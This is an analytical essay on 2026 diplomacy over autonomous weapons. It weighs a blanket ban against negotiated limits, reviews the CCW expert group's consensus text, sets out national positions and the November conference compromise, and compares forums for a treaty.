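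Palantir could be right that its software did not malfunction, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much. For example, software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that describes a building as military, and an officer who trusts the list may approve the building as a target.

The pace of the campaign also doesn't establish that the review was careless. One officer working 24 hours straight would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, but 20 officers working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. How long anyone spent reviewing the school, and what they looked at, matters more than the number of targets.

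Maven is decision-support software, so neither a blanket ban nor the ICRC's two tiers would have covered it. Requiring human approval would have changed nothing if a human had already approved the target. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have studied the old image for an hour without seeing a school. A rule that nobody could approve the target without a new picture of the building, taken shortly before the attack, might have saved the children.

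## A ban or negotiated limits as the aim of diplomacy

Limits such as a cap on search areas, or a rule that officers must see a fresh picture of the target, take effect only once governments accept them. Governments argued over new rules at several meetings in 2026, and hardly any asked for a blanket ban. Their deepest disagreement was over whether new rules should be legally binding.

### What campaigners and governments ask for

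Public appeals can still sound like calls for a blanket ban, even when the prohibitions sought are narrower. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said before the November conference that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human being lives or dies, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. Taken literally, that might rule out a ship's gun in automatic mode. The prohibitions he asked for covered weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", and weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

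Stop Killer Robots wants similar prohibitions, along with restrictions on other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch had rejected exemptions in 2016, but by 2025 it was calling for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Edwards.

At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), Cuba's delegate called for a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Under the definition that the expert group had adopted days earlier, such a ban would probably cover automatic missile defences as well as drones that hunt people. Mexico, Panama and Palestine asked for a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions. Outside government,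 Stuart Russell comes close to wanting a blanket ban, though he exempts antimissile defences.

How much a blanket ban differs from the campaign's demand depends on what "meaningful human control" requires. If a human must approve each attack, a ban on weapons without such control would prohibit every autonomous weapon. If a commander need only predict and limit what the weapon will do, the ban would still allow most existing systems. Negotiators would have to choose between these definitions, and leaving the phrase vague could deter navies whose weapons the campaign does not oppose from supporting a treaty.

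### Arguments for limits and for a clear prohibition

Supporters of limits want the military powers to join the treaty. A navy can accept a rule that lets it keep its missile defences, and it has less reason to break such a rule. Japan told the September meeting that it wanted norms "both universal and effective". A blanket ban would not meet either condition if only states without autonomous weapons joined it.

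Supporters of a clear prohibition hope to create a stigma. If most countries regard a weapon as shameful, allies may refuse to operate alongside a government that uses it, even if that government never signed the treaty, and manufacturers may stop selling it. Creating a stigma requires a rule simple enough for a journalist or a junior officer to apply, such as "Machines may not select people as targets." A limit on search time is less likely to create one, because few people would be outraged to learn that a munition had searched for three hours instead of the permitted two.

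A simple prohibition is also harder to dilute. A limit on duration needs either a number, which states will dispute, or a word such as "appropriate", which each state can interpret as it likes. The prohibition on selecting people has fewer words that states could weaken, although delegates could still argue about whether it covers the crew of a tank.

These arguments conflict only if the prohibition has to cover all autonomous weapons. A two-tier treaty would allow the defensive systems and still give the public something clear to condemn.

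### Letting norms grow from existing law

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban treaty in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected armies to automate one function at a time, leaving no obvious place to draw the line in a treaty. They also thought a ban would be hard to enforce and might rule out weapons that spare civilians. They wanted the United States to develop standards from the existing law of war, explain them publicly and discuss them with allies. Other armies might then adopt similar standards, and common practice would gradually become a norm.

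They were right about the small steps. A drone whose autonomous mode is one setting among several is the sort of weapon they had in mind, and the expert group spent years trying to define such weapons. The September report also fits their approach, because much of it explains how existing law applies. The American delegate praised it for that reason.

But their method depends on openness, and there was little of it in 2026. The Pentagon had not released its revised directive by late September, and American diplomats had helped remove the word "traceable" from the Geneva text. Russia was using the V2U in Ukraine under whatever rules it chose. Norms that grow from practice will reflect the practice of the armies that use these weapons most, and those armies may not be the most careful.

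### What the September consensus cost

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. Six months later the United States joined a consensus on "control and human judgment", which was a real concession, though the reversed word order made the phrase looser.

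The other side conceded more. In March, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. The final text lost the safeguards on predictability and the reference to ethics. Human Rights Watch noted that it also lost its references to international law in general and covers only international humanitarian law. This leaves out human rights law, which governs the police, so the text does little about autonomous weapons in law enforcement. Human Rights Watch blamed the cuts on several states, including Russia and the United States, but still thought the text good enough to start negotiations.

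Most parties did not ask for these cuts. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counts 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. However, the 76 states had endorsed versions from before the last week of bargaining, and some have not said that the result should be binding.

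Opponents of a treaty also take a large part in the discussion. Eight of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, nearly a third, do not support a binding instrument, although Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen opponents worldwide.

The September bargaining gives mixed evidence about which aim better survives negotiation. Negotiators kept the limits in the text but weakened them. The text never included the prohibition on targeting people, and Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that this prohibition was not under discussion in the expert group. A clear prohibition may be hard to weaken once states have adopted it, but under a consensus rule its opponents can keep it out of the text.

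### Why some governments oppose a binding treaty

The United States has resisted a treaty under presidents of both parties. In a 2017 paper published by the Department of Defense, it called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Four years later it proposed a code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. A new president alone seems unlikely to change the US position.

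The United States gave its current reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes. It argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them more easily as technology changed. It said a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, which would create separate legal regimes. It also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or needed new prohibitions, and that autonomous functions could even "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities".

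The argument about speed is odd, since the United States wanted five years to write its non-binding rules, while the ICRC and campaigners thought one year was enough for a treaty. The worry about separate regimes is reasonable, but guidelines that each state may ignore would not produce uniform practice either. The United States is right that a gun that fires only at missiles is not inherently indiscriminate. This is a reason to reject a blanket ban, but not to reject limits on targets, time and area, which assume that some uses are lawful.

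Russia's delegate told the September meeting, through an interpreter, that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify prohibitions. He thought the only answer was full compliance with existing law. Israel's delegate stressed that the expert group's report did not prejudge the nature of its recommendations, and spoke of "the abuse of international law by terrorist organizations". Israel also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to Dias (2026), in *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028*.

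Turkey gave the most detailed explanation, in a statement it read into the record hours before the group adopted its September report. It was ready to join the consensus, but said the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey understood several paragraphs on what states "must" do as restating duties each state already had under its own treaties. It denied that accepting these paragraphs made them customary law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed. It also understood the report to allow a weapon to protect itself and navigate autonomously within limits a human had authorised.

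A government can thus accept a consensus text and state on record that it changes nothing. These four governments object to new binding rules, not only to a blanket ban, so replacing a ban with limits does not meet their objection.

### China and India

China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in October when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In September, China's delegate had favoured "setting up new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped for a work plan acceptable to everyone. But China could support a treaty and give up very little if the treaty used the narrow definition it had proposed.

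India voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but it was not among the five opponents in October 2026. Its ambassador told the September meeting that the working definition and the elements based on a two-tier approach were "an important accomplishment". He wanted the work to stay in the CCW and proceed by consensus. He said that states face different security conditions and so should look for common ground "without leading to a fragmentation of the normative sphere", which presumably means without creating different rules for different groups of countries.

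India has not agreed to a binding treaty, but its praise for the two-tier approach is some evidence that limits can attract a large military power. A blanket ban would have given India no similar reason to take part.

### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the Review Conference that states start negotiating a treaty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The American proposal would have given the expert group five years and ruled out a binding result.

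On 16 November, the opening day, Russia prevented the conference from adopting its agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Six hours later the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, was still trying to resolve the dispute, while Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Some formal meetings were cancelled as a result of the dispute, Dias reports. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called disappointing, according to Anews.

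Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, WUWM reported. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak, Thoni said some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". ABC News gives the agreed word as "elaborate".

The choice of verb in a mandate may not matter much. A UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime negotiated one, and the General Assembly adopted it in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention. The CCW's expert group must first agree on whether it is writing a treaty, and Russia or the United States could block a recommendation to write one.

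Both sides gave something up. Washington accepted two years instead of five and lost its guarantee that the result would be non-binding. The seven states lost the word "negotiate" and any guarantee of a treaty. But a deadline puts more pressure on those who want rules than on those who don't, because if the group fails, armies will be as free in 2028 as they are now and will have had two more years of production.

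Thoni expects the group to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. A blanket ban has no obvious place in that work. Asking for a ban would not have won over the United States or Russia, and it might have lost the support of countries such as Czechia, which wanted to protect its air and missile defences. Limits were the better aim in 2026, but this more moderate request did not overcome the objection to binding law.

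### The choice of forum

Governments that want a treaty can keep working in the CCW or go around it. The table compares four routes.

| Route | What it takes to start | Who can block the text | Main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group, to 2028 | Already agreed | Any party | Taking part |
| Conference under the CCW's Article 8 | Agreement of 65 parties | Possibly any state present | Uncertain |
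| Conference called by the General Assembly | A majority vote | Depends on the conference's rules | Some likely to stay away |
| Treaty among willing states | A group of governments | Depends on rules the group chooses | Mostly outside |

The American delegate defended the CCW as "the best and most credible forum", with "all of the key countries", and Israel and South Korea also want the talks to stay there. But the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) notes that the CCW leaves out 66 members of the United Nations. The guide also rejects the argument that the world is too tense for negotiations, because states agreed on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. That comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because Washington and Moscow both wanted those treaties and neither now wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

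Article 8 of the CCW offers a way to proceed despite a single objector. A state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots explains. Panama mentioned this option in September, and Palestine asked for such a conference if the parties did not agree to negotiate.

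Seventy parties have said publicly that they are ready to negotiate, five more than the minimum. But the proposal would fail if six of them defected, and a government that favors negotiations may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start the negotiations, but one country could still block the result.

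The General Assembly avoids that problem because it decides by vote. Its disarmament committee passed a resolution in October by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The full Assembly normally votes on such resolutions in December, but no result had been reported by 5 December 2026. A second large majority would add political weight but would not oblige any state to attend a conference.

The Assembly can also adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority a few days later. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try this in 2028 if the expert group produces a good draft and one or two countries block it. This would work less well if supporters had already weakened the draft to satisfy those countries, so they have a reason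 to refuse some deletions, even at the risk of having no consensus.

A treaty among willing states could have the strongest terms. It could prohibit weapons that target people, which the September text does not, and states that stayed out of the negotiations could not remove the prohibition. Stop Killer Robots says that starting negotiations matters more than where they are held, and that states which value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. But most members would be giving up weapons they do not have. The treaty would not directly protect them from Russian drones, and it would depend on stigma to influence countries outside it.

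Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW suits a short prohibition better than detailed limits. Limits on search areas and times are mainly useful if the armies that use autonomous weapons accept them, so it makes sense to keep negotiating those in the CCW while its mandate lasts. A prohibition on machines that select people could begin with fewer members, as the landmine ban did. States could prepare one now without leaving the CCW, since the two-year mandate doesn't require them to wait until 2028 before drafting elsewhere.
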